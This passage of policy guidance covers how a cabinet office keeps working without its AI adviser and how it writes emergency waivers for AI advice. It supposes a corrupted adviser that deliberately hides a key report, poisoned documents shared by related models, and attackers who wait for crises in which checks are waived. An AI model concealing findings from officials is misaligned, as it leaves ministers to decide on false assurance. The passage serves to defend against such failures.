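The cabinet office can prepare by handling one real decision each quarter without the adviser, at a day's notice. It should record how long the work takes and which options staff miss. If each exercise takes longer than the last, the office is losing the skill and may need more analysts or fewer uses of AI. Staff also need an ordinary keyword search of the archive that works when the adviser is off, and somebody has to keep up personal contacts with embassies and outside lawyers. A second approved system helps if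 a supplier withdraws, but it helps less after the first system is compromised if the two run on related models or read the same poisoned documents.

### Emergencies

Refusing AI advice can also do harm. Suppose troops cross a border at midnight and ministers must agree on sanctions by eight. Three analysts can read only part of the 3,000-page file, so they may miss a report showing that the obvious measure would cut off an ally's medical supplies.

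Assume that the analysts alone would miss that report 40 per cent of the time, and an honest adviser 20 per cent. A corrupted adviser always hides it. If the analysts and the adviser search independently, the chances of missing the report are:

| Chance that the adviser is corrupted on this subject | Analysts alone | Adviser alone | Analysts and adviser together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 24% | 10% |
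| 50% | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% |

On these figures, ministers who switch off an adviser that is probably honest quadruple their chance of missing the report. Adding the adviser to the analysts' search never raises that chance, even if the adviser is certainly corrupted, but replacing the analysts with it could be disastrous. This assumes that the analysts search as hard as they would without the adviser, and that it doesn't waste their time with false leads.

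An emergency rule could let the AI adviser point officials to documents, which they can open and read in minutes, but forbid anyone from treating its failure to find a problem as evidence that there isn't one. Ministers should also choose a measure that lapses within days, so that officials can complete the fuller checks before any longer-lasting decision.

The cabinet office should write the waiver rule before an emergency, limit each waiver to perhaps 72 hours, and require a review of every briefing within a week. Somebody who isn't waiting for the advice should sign the waiver. Open-ended waiver powers are riskier. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI policy, including bans on particular uses. This alarmed the experts quoted in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). An attacker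 who knows that checks are waived in a crisis has a reason to wait for one, or to make an ordinary decision look urgent. If the office declares emergencies every few weeks, it should withdraw the waiver and build a case that covers urgent decisions as a regular use.
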